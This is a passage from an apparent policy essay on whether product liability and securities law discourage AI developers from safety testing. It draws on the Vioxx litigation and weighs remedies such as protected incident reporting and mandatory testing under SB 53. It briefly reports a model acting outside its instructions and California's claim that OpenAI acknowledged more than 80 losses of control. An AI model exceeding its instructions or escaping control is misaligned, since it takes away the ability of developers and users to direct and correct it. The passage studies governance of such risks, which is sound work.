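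A prospectus must describe the main risks of investing, which for an AI company plausibly include harmful behaviour by its models. Broad warnings give a company some protection, but not if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned investors about possible privacy problems without mentioning one it had already found. By the same reasoning, Anthropic or any other listed developer could not safely write that a model "may" act outside its instructions if it had found in testing that the model does so in ways that matter to the business.

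Securities law protects people who buy shares, so the requirement that information matter to investors would exclude many test results. Vioxx was a best-selling drug, so news about heart attacks mattered to Merck's shareholders. But a 1% rate of bad advice about medicines might not affect an AI company's revenue at all, even if the danger to users is serious.

### Whether liability discourages testing

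Every claim described so far depends on evidence that a company can avoid creating. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic defect of relying on liability to govern AI. A company that tests for a danger and records the results can later show that it was diligent, but plaintiffs can also use those records as evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew. Because that evidence may lead to punitive damages, a purely self-interested company might prefer not to test.

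He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators can demand tests from drug and car makers, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to investigate. They also employ many of the people who could discover the dangers. In his view, making developers liable without proof of carelessness would not solve this, because they would have even more reason to avoid evidence that a model caused harm and would no longer benefit from showing that they had been careful.

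Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks that dangerous abilities are emerging and that developers need a legal duty to investigate them. California's complaint illustrates his concern. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, and the state immediately used the number against the company.

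The Vioxx litigation supports part of this argument. Merck cancelled its planned trial of heart outcomes, and the lack of evidence from that trial then helped the company in court against the Garza family, Peterson and the investors who complained that it had not tested FitzGerald's hypothesis.

But there is little sign that Merck cancelled the trial for fear of lawsuits. It had a more obvious reason to avoid bad news, because it had forecast that a Warning on the label would halve sales of Vioxx. It would have had that reason even if nobody could sue. The prospect of litigation also didn't stop Merck's staff from recording their doubts in e-mails or calculating the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. The Vioxx case shows that a company can benefit from not knowing about a risk, but it is weak evidence that liability discourages companies from finding out.

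A drug trial with 20,000 patients is so expensive that a company may decline to run it whatever the law says. Simulating ten thousand conversations with an AI model costs little, so a developer's main reason not to test may be what the results could reveal. But outsiders can run similar tests on any model they can use, so a developer that chose not to test could soon see someone else publish the results. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, such as those in the Hugging Face incident.

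### Ways to keep developers testing

Kierans and colleagues dispute the objection, arguing that good safety records reduce a responsible company's liability because American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable. Their evidence comes mainly from other industries, including research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that documented safety practices help nuclear operators. The drug cases offer some support. The Vioxx settlement gave claims less weight if the person had started the drug after the label disclosed the VIGOR results, and Roche defeated the Accutane lawsuits because it had warned doctors. But in both cases the company benefited from disclosing a danger, which doesn't show that companies benefit from looking for dangers.

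Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or failing to hire independent evaluators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. But most of these penalties apply only after somebody has won a case, so Merck would not have faced one in the Garza case, which the family lost for lack of studies. To work, such penalties would need either a looser rule on causation, such as Calabresi's, or a regulator who could impose them without waiting for an injured person to win. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough.

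Protected reporting would let developers tell a regulator about bad results without handing them to plaintiffs. New York has adopted part of this idea. From January, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and according to Bot Mutiny, those reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy may encourage candour, but Merck was already fairly candid with the FDA about VIGOR. It was less candid with doctors and patients, and a confidential system would have left them no better informed. A narrower protection would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as proof of fault but still require the company to disclose the underlying results. Similarly, plaintiffs in American courts generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent.

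Mandatory testing deals with the incentive most directly, because a company cannot profit from ignorance if it has to run the test. SB 53 is only a partial step, since it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks but lets them write the framework themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The approach depends on government bodies being able to check companies' claims, and the report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

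A regulator would also have to know which tests to demand. The FDA's reviewer had raised the question of Vioxx's heart risk before approval, but with AI the developer will often be the first to suspect a new danger. A list of required tests would therefore need an added rule that any developer who finds a warning sign, such as a fivefold rise in harmful advice, must investigate it and report the result within a fixed time.
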